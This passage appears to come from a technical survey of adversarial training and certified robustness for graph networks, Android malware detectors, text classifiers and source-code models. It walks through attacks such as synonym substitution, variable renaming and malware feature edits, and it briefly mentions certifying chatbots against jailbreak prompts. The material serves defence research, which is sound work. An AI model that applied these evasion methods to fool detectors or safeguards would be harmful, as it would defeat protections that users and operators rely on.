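They let each $s_{uv}$ take any value from 0 to 1 and run PGD. A link with weight 0.3 contributes 30% as much to its neighbour as a full link. After the last step, they use each $s_{uv}$ as the probability of flipping that pair, sample several graphs, and keep the most damaging one within the limit. Training on these attacks made their networks more robust.

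In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note that earlier tests of such defences commonly used nodes from the same graph for training and testing. The model had already seen the test nodes' unaltered links during training, so a method that memorised those links and ignored the attacked graph would appear perfectly robust. To avoid this, they add the test nodes after training.

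They also limit the changes around each node, because with only a total limit, an attacker can replace all the links of a paper with few citations, and its original label may then no longer be right. With these adjustments and more flexible networks, which can learn how much weight to give near and distant neighbours, adversarial training became one of the strongest defences against altered links.

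### From feature vectors back to real files

An edited graph is itself the model's input, but a malware detector's features only summarize a file. The attacker has to produce a working program, and a feature vector found by gradient steps may not correspond to one. Li and colleagues trace much of the problem to "side-effect" features, which change as a result of other changes.

For example, an Android app can hide a call to a suspicious function by using Java reflection, which looks up the function by name while the app runs. Reflection needs its own function calls, which are also features. If the first feature records the suspicious call and the second records reflection, the original malware is $(1,0)$ and the edited app is $(0,1)$. An attack that treats the features as independent may remove the call and produce $(0,0)$ instead. If training uses only $(0,0)$, the detector may learn to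 flag that vector and still miss the edited app.

Li and colleagues ignore such dependencies instead of listing them all and searching only combinations that a real app can have. They train against the larger set, which contains $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ as well as the original. The highest loss over this set is at least as high as the highest over real apps, so a detector that resists the worst vector in the set also resists the worst real app.

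This argument holds only if the larger set includes the features of every app the attacker can build, and if training makes the detector resist the worst vector in that set, not just the one that gradient steps find. The larger set can also reduce accuracy, because training forces the detector to flag feature combinations that no malware has.

To make the search more reliable, PAD adds a second network that gives unusual vectors a high score, $\psi(x')$. An attacker then has to fool the malware detector without looking unusual, so the attack maximises

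$$L(\theta,x',1)-\lambda\,\psi(x').$$

The second network's score is convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. If the malware detector's loss is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, subtracting this score can make the whole expression concave. Any local maximum is then global, so gradient steps can find it. The second network also learns to flag fractional values such as 0.4 as unusual, so Li and colleagues train it without rounding. Their measurements suggest that the expression is closer to concave than for an ordinary detector, but on Malscan it still curved upwards in some directions, so the guarantee does not fully apply there.

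PAD was more robust than the other defences tested under most attacks. Against a repeated mixture of three PGD attacks, it detected 88.7% of altered malware on Drebin and 83.5% on Malscan. Adversarial training with a mixture of attacks but no second network detected 69.6% and 47.1%. PAD did worse against a simpler attack that makes malware resemble each of 30 harmless apps in turn and submits whichever version gets through. It detected 74.3% on Drebin and 53.7% on Malscan, so training had not made it resist the worst vector in the larger set. PAD also raised the share of harmless apps that its malware detector flagged from 0.5% to 2.4% on Drebin and from 2.7% to 8.6% on Malscan.

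Li and colleagues then translated the feature changes into edits of real apps. PAD again did well against the gradient-based attacks and had limited success against imitation of harmless apps, so its robustness carried over to files in this test. But the translation sometimes broke the app. Of 100 randomly chosen Drebin apps, 80 worked in an automated test beforehand and only 65 to 68 worked afterwards. Li and colleagues also selected the changes in feature space, so an attacker who edits files directly and checks each version against the detector could look for working apps that this procedure would miss.

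## Bounding the loss over every allowed substitution

Searches and gradient steps can both miss the allowed sentence with the highest loss. Certified training instead computes an upper bound on the loss over all allowed sentences and adjusts the weights to lower that bound. A low enough bound proves that no allowed substitution changes the prediction.

### A bound for a sum of word scores

The simplest case is a classifier that gives each word a score, adds up the scores, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose the first word scores 1.0 and its only substitute scores 0.4. The second word scores 0.5 and its only substitute scores −0.2. The third scores −0.3 and has no substitute. The original sentence totals 1.2. Taking the lowest score at each position gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is below zero, so the prediction is not certified.

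For a 20-word sentence with eight substitutes per word, this method requires looking up 180 scores instead of evaluating $1.2\times10^{19}$ sentences. The bound is exact here because the attacker can choose each word independently, and the sentence with both substitutes does score −0.1. In a deep network, later layers combine the words, and the lowest values of the different parts may never occur in the same sentence, so the bound may not be exact.

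### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends this calculation to neural networks by tracking a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that it could train large image classifiers. It has four steps for text:

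1. For each coordinate of a word's embedding, take the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed embeddings.
2. Pass the box through a linear layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. If the box has centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, the new box has
$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$
where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.
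3. Apply ReLU to both ends of each range. This is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input rises.
4. At the output, take the lower end of the correct label's score and the upper end of every other label's score. The cross-entropy of these scores is the upper bound on the loss.

The embeddings used earlier were $(0,0)$ for "dull", $(3,1)$ for "slow" and $(1,3)$ for "boring". The box around them runs from 0 to 3 in both coordinates, so its centre is $(1.5, 1.5)$ and its half-widths are 1.5. Suppose the network computes $a=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $b=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, and the correct label leads by $4-a-b$. The range of $x_1-x_2$ has centre 0 and half-width 3, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 3. IBP therefore gives the lead a lower bound of $4-3-3=-2$ and does not certify the prediction.

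The prediction is in fact robust, since the lead is 4 for "dull" and 2 for each substitute. Part of the error comes from the box, which contains points that are not words, and the lead at these points can be as low as 1. The rest arises because interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although they can never both be positive. A simpler example is $x+(-x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1. The sum is always 0, but interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and returns −2 to 2.

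Such errors accumulate with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced part of the calculation in CROWN, a more precise method, with intervals. This moved the output bounds by at most 5.6 in a four-layer network, but by up to 792 in a six-layer one. CROWN bounds the output by linear functions of the original input, so $x$ and $-x$ can cancel, but it needs more computation and memory than intervals do.

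### Training the network to fit its bounds

Gowal and colleagues found that a network can learn weights for which the intervals are tight. The training objective mixes the ordinary loss with the upper bound $U$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,U(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

In the sum-of-scores example, the ordinary loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1.2})\approx0.26$ and the bound is $\ln(1+e^{0.1})\approx0.74$. The bound consists of ordinary network operations, so backpropagation can differentiate it directly and no inner search is needed. Computing it takes about as long as two forward passes. Training starts with boxes of zero size and enlarges them gradually, because full-size boxes make the early bounds too loose to learn from.

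On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues proved an accuracy of 91.95%, using a slower exact solver for the final check. Madry and colleagues' network had 89.3% accuracy under attack at that radius. On CIFAR10 at 8/255, the proven accuracy was 32.04%, well below the 45.8% that PGD training reached under a 20-step attack.

### Certified training on text

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a text with one of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, which gives the median IMDB review about $10^{31}$ versions. They derived interval rules for the multiplications in LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that control their memory) and for attention layers, which weight words relative to each other.

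In the table, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under a genetic attack. The SNLI model adds up word embeddings before classifying the input.

| Model and training | Under genetic attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional: ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional: random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional: IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
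| IMDB, LSTM: IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings: ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, summed embeddings: IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the convolutional network trained with IBP, the two limits are less than a point apart. For the one trained on random substitutions, the limits rule out very little, because the bounds are far too loose on a network that wasn't trained with them. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours. An epoch of IBP training took two to four times as long as an epoch of ordinary training.

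IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The robust IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper did not help, so keeping the intervals tight seems to limit what the network can learn. Jia and colleagues also had to train an extra layer to rearrange the embeddings before they computed the boxes. Without it, certified accuracy on held-out reviews never exceeded 52.2%.

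A box around every word allows all the words to change at once, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can change only a few. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) instead take every sentence with a single substitution, stretch its difference from the original by a factor of $k$, the limit on substitutions, and form the convex hull of the resulting points and the original. Any sentence with $k$ changes is the average of $k$ of these stretched points, so it lies inside the hull.

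In the sum-of-scores example, the two substitutions lower the total by 0.6 and 0.7. With a limit of one change, the lowest total in the hull is $1.2-0.7=0.5$, so the prediction is certified. With a limit of two, the hull's lower bound is $1.2-2\times0.7=-0.2$, which is slightly looser than the box's exact −0.1. The hull is therefore most useful when the attacker can change only a small part of the text.

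Huang and colleagues trained shallow convolutional networks on SST film-review sentences. The attacker could make up to three changes, either replacing letters with neighbouring keys or replacing words with synonyms. This allows at most 1,436,026 versions of a sentence for letters and 5,136 for words, few enough to test them all:

| Training | Letters: unaltered | HotFlip attack | Every version | Words: unaltered | HotFlip attack | Every version |
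|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| HotFlip examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

With letter substitutions, HotFlip training appeared slightly better than IBP under the HotFlip attack, but its accuracy fell to 25.8% when every allowed version was tested. One change the attack missed was from "you've seen them a million times" to "you've sern them a million times". With word substitutions, where the list is much shorter, HotFlip training was within two points of IBP and lost no accuracy on unaltered text. Certified training was therefore worth using only where there were too many versions for the search to cover.

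### Searching some changes and bounding others

Deleting a word moves every later word one place to the left, so each position's box would have to include the next word too. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's A3T method (*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, 2020) avoids this by searching over deletions, insertions and duplications, and bounding the loss only over substitutions.

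Suppose the attacker may delete one minor word from "They are at school" and replace others with synonyms. The search tries the deletions and keeps a few sentences with high losses, such as "They at school". A3T then computes an upper bound on the loss over the substitutions in each of these sentences and trains on the highest bound. This bound can be lower than the true worst-case loss if the search missed the worst deletion, or much higher if the bound is loose, so it doesn't prove anything about the full set of changes.

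Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their models on every allowed version. In the word test, the attacker could delete two minor words, duplicate two words and replace two with synonyms. In the letter test, the attacker could insert one letter and replace another, both with neighbouring keys. Both tests used SST:

| Training | Words: unaltered | Every version | Letters: unaltered | Every version |
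|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 42.4% | 77.0% | 24.4% |
| HotFlip examples | 81.2% | 51.0% | 76.1% | 33.4% |
| A3T, HotFlip search | 78.8% | 55.1% | 72.4% | 44.7% |
| A3T, full search | 77.7% | 59.8% | 71.6% | 55.2% |

Bounding every change can lower accuracy on unaltered sentences much more than A3T does. When the attacker could swap two adjacent letters and replace one letter, training with bounds alone gave 58.8% accuracy, compared with at least 70.2% for A3T. With A3T, the designer has to decide by hand which changes to search and which to bound.

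### Guarantees from random sampling

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) provides a different kind of certificate, which needs only the model's outputs. It randomly replaces words in a text with related words, classifies many such samples, and predicts the most common label. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the underlying model.

It works because an attacker who swaps one synonym for another barely changes the samples. Each word has a sampling set of up to 100 related words. If $q_i$ is the smallest fraction of word $i$'s set that it shares with the set of any synonym, then no attack on the text can change a label's share of the votes by more than

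$$1-\prod_i q_i .$$

Suppose two words have $q_i=0.9$ and the rest have $q_i=1$. An attack can then change each label's share of the votes by at most $1-0.81=0.19$. If the correct label has 80% of the votes and the other label has 20%, its lead can fall from 60 points to no lower than 22, so the prediction is certified. With five such words the limit is 0.41, and the lead could disappear. Long texts can still get a certificate because words in a small group of connected synonyms share a single sampling set and therefore have $q_i=1$.

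On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews with BERT. With a convolutional network they certified 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' method on the same synonym lists. Certified accuracy depended on the size of the sampling sets. It fell to 65.58% with 20 words per set, because the sets overlapped too little, and to 65.13% with 1,000, because the samples lost too much of the original meaning. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of samples, so each certificate has a small chance, such as 1%, of being wrong.

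Another option is to hide most of the text. If the model receives $s$ randomly chosen words out of $n$, and the attacker has changed $d$ words, the chance that it receives none of the changed ones is $\binom{n-d}{s}/\binom{n}{s}$. *CluCERT* (2025) uses this fact to build a certificate for large language models. With 20 words, two changes and five visible words, the chance is 55%. With two visible words it rises to 81%, but the model has much less information. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies a similar method to prompts meant to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. It always keeps the tokens that give the prompt its structure, so its guarantee can cover only changes to other tokens.

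Random deletion also handles insertions. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses it to certify that a prediction stays the same for every text within a given edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose an attacker inserts two words and sampling deletes each word with probability 0.9. Both inserted words are then deleted 81% of the time, and what remains looks like a sample from the original text. A label that gets 95% of the votes on samples of the original therefore gets at least 0.81 × 0.95, or about 77%, on samples of the edited text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute for such certificates that needs less computation.

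*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses a single forward pass, without sampling, to certify predictions against edits. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the method divides each layer's output by the most that one edit can change it, which limits the effect of an edit on the final scores. On AG News, a collection of news articles, the method certified 38.80% of predictions against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

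### How large a model the bounds reach

Recent certified training on word substitutions still uses small networks. *S-GBT* trains LSTMs and convolutional networks with a penalty on limits for the first and second derivatives of the output. If $M_j$ and $T_{jk}$ are these limits, changing the embeddings by $\delta$ changes an output by at most

$$\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

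The paper reports 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo data set, about 23 percentage points higher than when only the first derivatives are limited. It also notes that certified defences often assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which is rarely realistic. A proof for one list does not cover synonyms missing from it.

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and modern chatbots, are harder to bound. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) trained one with certified bounds for film reviews, but *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) was still developing ways to carry bounds through BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The 2026 paper aims to prove claims about how parts of a trained network behave, which is easier than training a robust one. In BERT-tiny's first layer, even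 a ball of radius 0.002 gave bounds too wide to tell two attention heads apart, while a set fitted to actual paraphrases gave bounds tight enough to do so.

Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, but they tested only fully connected and convolutional networks. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that limiting a transformer's sensitivity everywhere reduces accuracy and certifies only very small changes, because attention has to respond strongly to some words. Sampling avoids these obstacles and already scales to large language models, but its guarantees weaken with each word the attacker may change, and every prediction requires running the model many times.

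## Training models of source code against program changes

A programmer can rename variables, add unused code or rewrite a loop without changing what a program does, but a model that reads the code may still change its answer. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) shows this with code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. Given a short Java method that sorts an array, code2vec correctly predicts "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changes the prediction to "contains", with a probability of 99.97%. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` instead changes the prediction to "escape".

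If the label depends only on what the code does, training doesn't need a filter to check that changes preserve the program's meaning. But the search is harder than for word substitutions because the attacker can change a program's structure as well as its words.

### An attacker who may make k edits

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2020) adapts the Madry et al. objective to such edits. The attacker has a list of semantics-preserving transformations, each of which takes a program and returns an equivalent one. Some also take a parameter, such as the new name when renaming a variable.

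A $k$-adversary may apply up to $k$ transformations in a row and choose the parameters of each. If $Q^k$ is the set of all such sequences, including the empty one, and $q(x)$ is the program that results from applying the sequence $q$ to $x$, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q\in Q^k} L(\theta,q(x),y)\Big].$$

Unlike word substitutions, these edits can make further edits possible. An attacker allowed two edits can insert an unused loop and then unroll that loop, which did not exist in the original program.

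### One attack on a small function

Suppose a model has to predict the name of this Python function, which is "total", and the attacker may make one edit:

```python
def METHOD(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

The attack first applies each transformation without choosing a name, leaving an unfinished program that Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a sketch. Renaming `s` gives a sketch with a hole in the four places where `s` was. Adding code that never runs gives another sketch, with the line `if False: HOLE = 1` at the top.

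Each hole starts with a placeholder token so the model can process the sketch. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each hole, with one entry for every name in the vocabulary. All four holes in the renaming sketch must get the same name, so the attack adds their gradients. Suppose the totals are 1.7 for `p`, 1.4 for `max`, 0.9 for `file` and −0.1 for the placeholder. The loop already uses `p`, and reusing it would turn `s = s + p` into `p = p + p`, which would change what the program does. The attack therefore picks `max`, with a predicted increase in loss of 1.4 − (−0.1) = 1.5. HotFlip uses the same estimate for words.

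In the other sketch, the best name might be `sort`. The attack then runs the model on both finished programs. If the loss is 1.1 with `max` and 1.6 with the unused `sort`, training uses the version with `sort`, keeps the label "total", and updates the weights.

### Preparing the sketches before training

The transformations work on a program's syntax tree, whose nodes are parts of the program such as loops, assignments and names, but the model reads the program in a different form. A sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model, for example, reads a list of tokens and writes out the predicted name piece by piece. Changing a name in the tree also changes a token in the list, so the model's gradient can guide the choice of name. Adding a line, however, shifts every later token, and a line can't be partly added, so there is no gradient to follow and the attack can only choose the structure by trying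 different versions.

Parsing and transforming every program again at each update would be slow, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepare the sketches before training and choose only the names at each update. With ten sketches per program and 20 passes through the data, they transform each program ten times instead of 200. The sketches don't go out of date as offline adversarial texts do, because they don't depend on the model's weights.

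Preparing every sketch becomes impractical as $k$ grows. Eight kinds of edit can form $8^5 = 32{,}768$ ordered sequences of five, and the different places where each edit could go add more possibilities. Training can then use only a sample of the possible sketches and may miss the worst one.

### What PSPACE-hardness means here

Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, so this result is stronger than the NP-hardness of word substitution.

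The search can be this hard because a sequence of edits can carry out a computation. An unused text constant in a program can hold the memory of any computer with $n$ bits of memory, and each edit can rewrite the constant just as one step of the computer would rewrite its memory. These edits preserve the program's behaviour because the program never uses the constant. Suppose the model's loss is high when the constant shows that the computer has accepted its input, and low otherwise. The attacker can then reach a high loss within $k$ edits exactly when the computer accepts within $k$ steps. An algorithm that always found the best attack would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

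The argument needs a very large $k$, because a computer with $n$ bits of memory can take up to $2^n$ steps before it repeats a state, so it doesn't apply to an attacker limited to one or five edits. For a fixed $k$ and a finite list of names, the number of sequences grows only polynomially with the length of the program, but it can still be far too large to check. If a function has 40 places to edit and each edit can use any of 10,000 names, there are 400,000 single edits and about $10^{28}$ sequences of five.

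### What adversarial training achieved

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how well models predict method names using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the predicted word parts that are right, and recall is the share of the correct parts that the model predicts. If the correct name is `getTotalPrice` and the model predicts `getPrice`, precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the scale used below. The table shows the scores of a seq2seq model on two collections of Java methods:

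| Data | Training | F1, unaltered | F1, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| java-small | Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 |
| java-small | Adversarial | 40.7 | 32.0 |
| CodeSearchNet Java, five transformations | Ordinary | 32.3 | 9.8 |
| CodeSearchNet Java, five transformations | Adversarial | 37.8 | 29.7 |

With five transformations, the attack cut the ordinary model's score by 70% and the adversarially trained model's by 21%. On java-small, the ordinary model lost 38% and the adversarially trained model lost 21%.

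Data augmentation, which trains on transformed programs without searching for the most harmful ones, reached 27.8 under attack on java-small. This gave about half the improvement of adversarial training. The other half required choosing edits that raise the loss, which is consistent with the difference between random and searched word substitutions.

Adversarial training also raised the scores on unaltered code, by 2.9 and 5.5 points. This may be because programmers on different projects name the same things differently. A model that relies on one project's variable names will do worse on another, and training on renamed programs reduces that reliance. The scores under attack are probably too high, because the attack chooses a name for each hole using only a gradient estimate and can miss a more harmful one.

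Adversarial training helped code2seq less. This model reads paths through the syntax tree, each connecting two leaves, such as two uses of a variable, so a single edit can affect more of its input. If a function has 20 leaves and a variable accounts for four of them, renaming it changes 20% of the leaves but 70 of the 190 paths between leaves, or 37%. Edits to the structure also change paths whose end points stay the same. Code2seq also reads only a random sample of the paths, so the name with the largest gradient may depend on the sample, which would make the attack used in training less reliable. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require varying the model's input while keeping the rest of the training the same.

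### Letting the model depend on less of the program

Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, trained models to predict the type of each variable and expression in a program, such as number or string. Adversarial training alone improved robustness by 0 to 7%, depending on the network, while their full method improved it by 15%.

They explain that existing models usually process the whole program for every prediction, so an edit anywhere in a program, which can be hundreds of lines long, can affect every prediction. In one of their examples, renaming the string parameter `hex` to `color` makes the model predict with a confidence of 0.9 that it is a number. The model still gets the type of a nearby call to `parseInt` right, but its confidence falls from 1.0 to 0.6.

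Their method has several parts:

1. The model may abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. The training objective has the same min-max form, but the loss now allows for abstention, and the model counts as robust if it either abstains or predicts the right type after every allowed edit.
2. A pruning step removes the parts of the program that don't matter for the prediction. The model represents a program as a graph, and information travels along its edges. Bielik and Vechev use gradients to measure how much each node matters, then keep the fewest edges that still connect the important nodes to the place where the model makes its prediction.
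3. Adversarial training runs on the pruned graphs.
4. The first model's predictions become part of the program, and another model trains on the cases where the first one abstained. Once the type of `parseInt` is known, for example, the next model can learn that `v` in `v = parseInt(...)` has the same type.

For `parseInt`, the model needs only the function's name and the fact that the program calls it with two arguments. The argument names no longer reach the model, so the attacker gains nothing by changing them. The pruning rule depends only on the kinds of nodes and edges, so renaming variables can't restore a removed edge. Inserted code may still reach the model if it adds edges of a kind that the rule keeps.

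A model that always abstains would be perfectly robust by this definition, so readers can't interpret a robustness figure without knowing how often the model makes a prediction. Abstention also doesn't catch confident mistakes like the one about `color`, unless the threshold is above 0.9.

### Choosing where to edit and what to write

Yefet and colleagues studied a narrower attacker who can rename one variable or add one unused variable. Their attack, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), takes a gradient step on the variable's one-hot vector $v$ and picks the name with the largest entry in the result:

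$$v' = \text{one-hot}\Big(\arg\max_j\big[v+\eta\,\nabla_v L(\theta,x,y)\big]_j\Big)$$

The step size $\eta$ has to be large enough for the attack to change the current name. Suppose the gradient is −0.5 for the current name and 2 for the best alternative. With $\eta = 0.1$, their entries after the step are 0.95 and 0.2, so the attack keeps the current name. With $\eta = 1$, they are 0.5 and 2, so the name changes. DAMP can repeat the step and try several of the highest-scoring names each time. It succeeded in up to 94% of cases when any wrong prediction counted as a success, and in up to 89% when the model had to predict a specific wrong label that the attacker had chosen in advance.

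Yefet and colleagues compared several defences. Their version of adversarial training adds the loss on the original program to the loss on a version altered by one step of the attack, and makes training about three times slower. Another defence trains the model normally, then makes a single pass through altered programs only. A third doesn't retrain the model. It finds the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average embedding of the other names and values in the code, and replaces that variable with an "unknown" token if the distance is above a threshold.

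Some of the defences greatly reduced the attack's success while lowering accuracy on unaltered code by only about 2% in relative terms. But in the tests, the attacker doesn't know about a filter placed in front of the model. An attacker who knew about the filter could choose only names close to the average, which the filter would leave in place.

When a program can be edited in many places, choosing the place before the name can miss the best attack. Suppose an edit at place A gives a loss of 0.5 with the name `tmp` and 0.6 with `buf`, while an edit at place B gives 0.3 with `tmp` and 1.1 with `buf`. An attacker who compares the places using `tmp` picks A and ends with a loss of 0.6, but one who chooses the place and name together finds the loss of 1.1 at B with `buf`.

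Srikant and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, optimise both choices. One can write the altered token at place $i$ as

$$x_i' = (1-z_i)\,x_i + z_i\,u_i,\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_i z_i\le k,$$

where $x_i$ is the original token as a one-hot vector, $u_i$ is the new one, and $z_i$ is 1 if the attacker edits that place. Relaxing $z$ and $u$ to continuous values allows gradient steps on both. The loss can have many small peaks where such steps get stuck, so Srikant and colleagues average it over random shifts of the point, which smooths out the peaks. On a seq2seq model, their best attack was 52% better than an earlier state-of-the-art attack. They also report that training with the new attack produced more robust models.

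### What a theory of discrete adversarial training has to cover

In *Discrete Adversarial Attack to Models of Code*, Gao, Wang and Wang (2023) describe their main contribution to defence as a theoretical foundation for adversarial training against semantics-preserving edits. They report that their version of the training improved the robustness of every model they tested by the widest margin, both against their own attack and against the best earlier ones. According to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), Gao, Wang and Wang's attack selects features that are critical to the model and injects them into the program under attack.

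Danskin's theorem justifies the usual weight update if the attack returns the worst program and no other program ties with it. When the attack misses the worst program, there can be no general guarantee about what training achieves without further assumptions.

An example with a single weight $w$ shows this. Suppose the loss is $(1-w)^2$ on a renamed version of a program and $w^2$ on a version with inserted code. At $w=0$, these losses are 1 and 0. If the attack tries only renaming, training moves $w$ to 1, where the losses are 0 and 1. The training loss has fallen from 1 to 0, but the worst-case loss is still 1. An attack that tried both edits would have led to $w=0.5$, where both losses are 0.25. Any theorem that guarantees robustness therefore has to assume something about how thoroughly the attack searches, or how the losses on different edits are related.

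### Removing the differences before the model reads the code

Normalisation is a simpler alternative to adversarial training. It rewrites every program in a standard form before the model reads it. If a normaliser $N$ turns all allowed versions of a program into the same text, the inner maximisation disappears:

$$N(x')=N(x)\text{ for every }x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_{x'\in\mathcal{P}(x)}L(\theta,N(x'),y)=L(\theta,N(x),y)$$

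If normalisation maps every allowed version of a program to the same form, the model gives the same prediction for all of them, whatever its weights. Ordinary training on the normalised programs therefore solves the robust training problem without computing an attack or a bound.

Two of the defences that Yefet and colleagues tested are normalisers that replace every variable name with the same "unknown" token. One does this only when the model is in use, and the other does it during training as well. Yefet and colleagues call both "100% robust by construction" against renaming, but a single token hides which uses refer to the same variable. Numbering the variables in order of appearance preserves this information. In the function above, `prices`, `s` and `p` become `v1`, `v2` and `v3`, and any renaming of these variables gives the same normalised code.

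An attacker can disturb the numbering by adding an unused variable at the top of the function body, which takes the name `v2` and shifts the others. The normaliser therefore has to remove unused variables before it numbers the rest. More generally, its rules must give the same result for every allowed version, which is harder for some edits than for others:

| Edit | Can a normaliser undo it? |
|---|---|
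| Changing layout or comments | Yes, by reformatting the code |
| Renaming local variables | Yes, by numbering them |
| Writing `b > a` for `a < b` | Yes, if evaluating either side has no other effects |
| Swapping independent statements | Only where it can show that they are independent |
| Adding code that never runs | Only where it can show that the code never runs |
| Replacing one algorithm with another | Not in general |

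Two edits that are easy to undo separately can be hard to undo together. For example, a program might create several identical nodes and link pairs of them in an order that doesn't matter. Renaming the variables relabels the nodes, and swapping statements reorders the links. A normaliser that undid both would have to solve the graph isomorphism problem, which is to recognise when two graphs are the same apart from their labels. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for this problem, though existing software solves most practical cases quickly.

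Code that never runs is a bigger obstacle to normalisation. A normaliser can easily delete a block that begins `if False:`. To delete one that begins `if n * n % 4 == 2:`, it must establish that the condition is always false, because the square of a whole number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. An attacker can use harder conditions, and Yefet and colleagues point out that detecting unreachable code is undecidable in general. Normalisation therefore works best against a known, limited set of edits and provides no guarantee against others.

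If an attacker may rename every variable to anything, a fully robust model must give the same answer for all choices of names. Normalising the names therefore removes no information that such a model could use. The usual objection to normalisation is that it discards useful information, since a variable called `total` is a good hint about what a function does. An adversarially trained model can use such hints to do better on unaltered code, but only by remaining somewhat vulnerable to renaming.

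The case for adversarial training over normalisation is stronger if the attacker can make only a few edits. An attacker who can rename one variable out of ten leaves nine informative names, and adversarial training can teach a model to rely on several names. A normaliser that replaces every variable name with a numbered placeholder discards those nine names too. A sensible combination is to normalise whatever carries no useful information, such as layout, and use adversarial training for the rest.

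Naming conventions also differ between teams. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that enforcing a single standard is impractical, so developers need to test code models under many naming styles. This is a good reason not to rely on programmers to write uniform code, but it matters less for a normaliser that changes only the copy the model reads. However, choosing standard descriptive names automatically is much harder than numbering variables.

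The loss of information is most serious when the label depends on style. Authorship attribution identifies a programmer from their code, and *Security of Language Models for Code* describes an attack that imitated a chosen programmer's style and succeeded 77.3% and 81.3% of the time against two attribution methods. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) applies normalisation to this task. A normaliser removes the names and layout that an attacker can imitate, but it also removes some of the evidence about who wrote the program, so the method can succeed only if the remaining features still distinguish programmers.

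*Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) uses a large language model as a judge to protect code models by purifying their inputs. The judge might detect suspicious code that no fixed rule covers, but it isn't guaranteed to turn two equivalent programs into the same text, so the inner maximisation remains.

### Code language models

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested pretrained code models on functions changed by four kinds of edit, such as negating a condition, converting one kind of loop to another, or reversing a comparison. Most of the models became worse at detecting vulnerable code, although they performed moderately well on the loop and comparison edits. UniXcoder, however, performed consistently. The paper credits its contrastive pretraining, which teaches a model to give matching inputs similar representations and other inputs different ones. The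 edits were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how UniXcoder would perform against an attacker who searches for edits that fool it.

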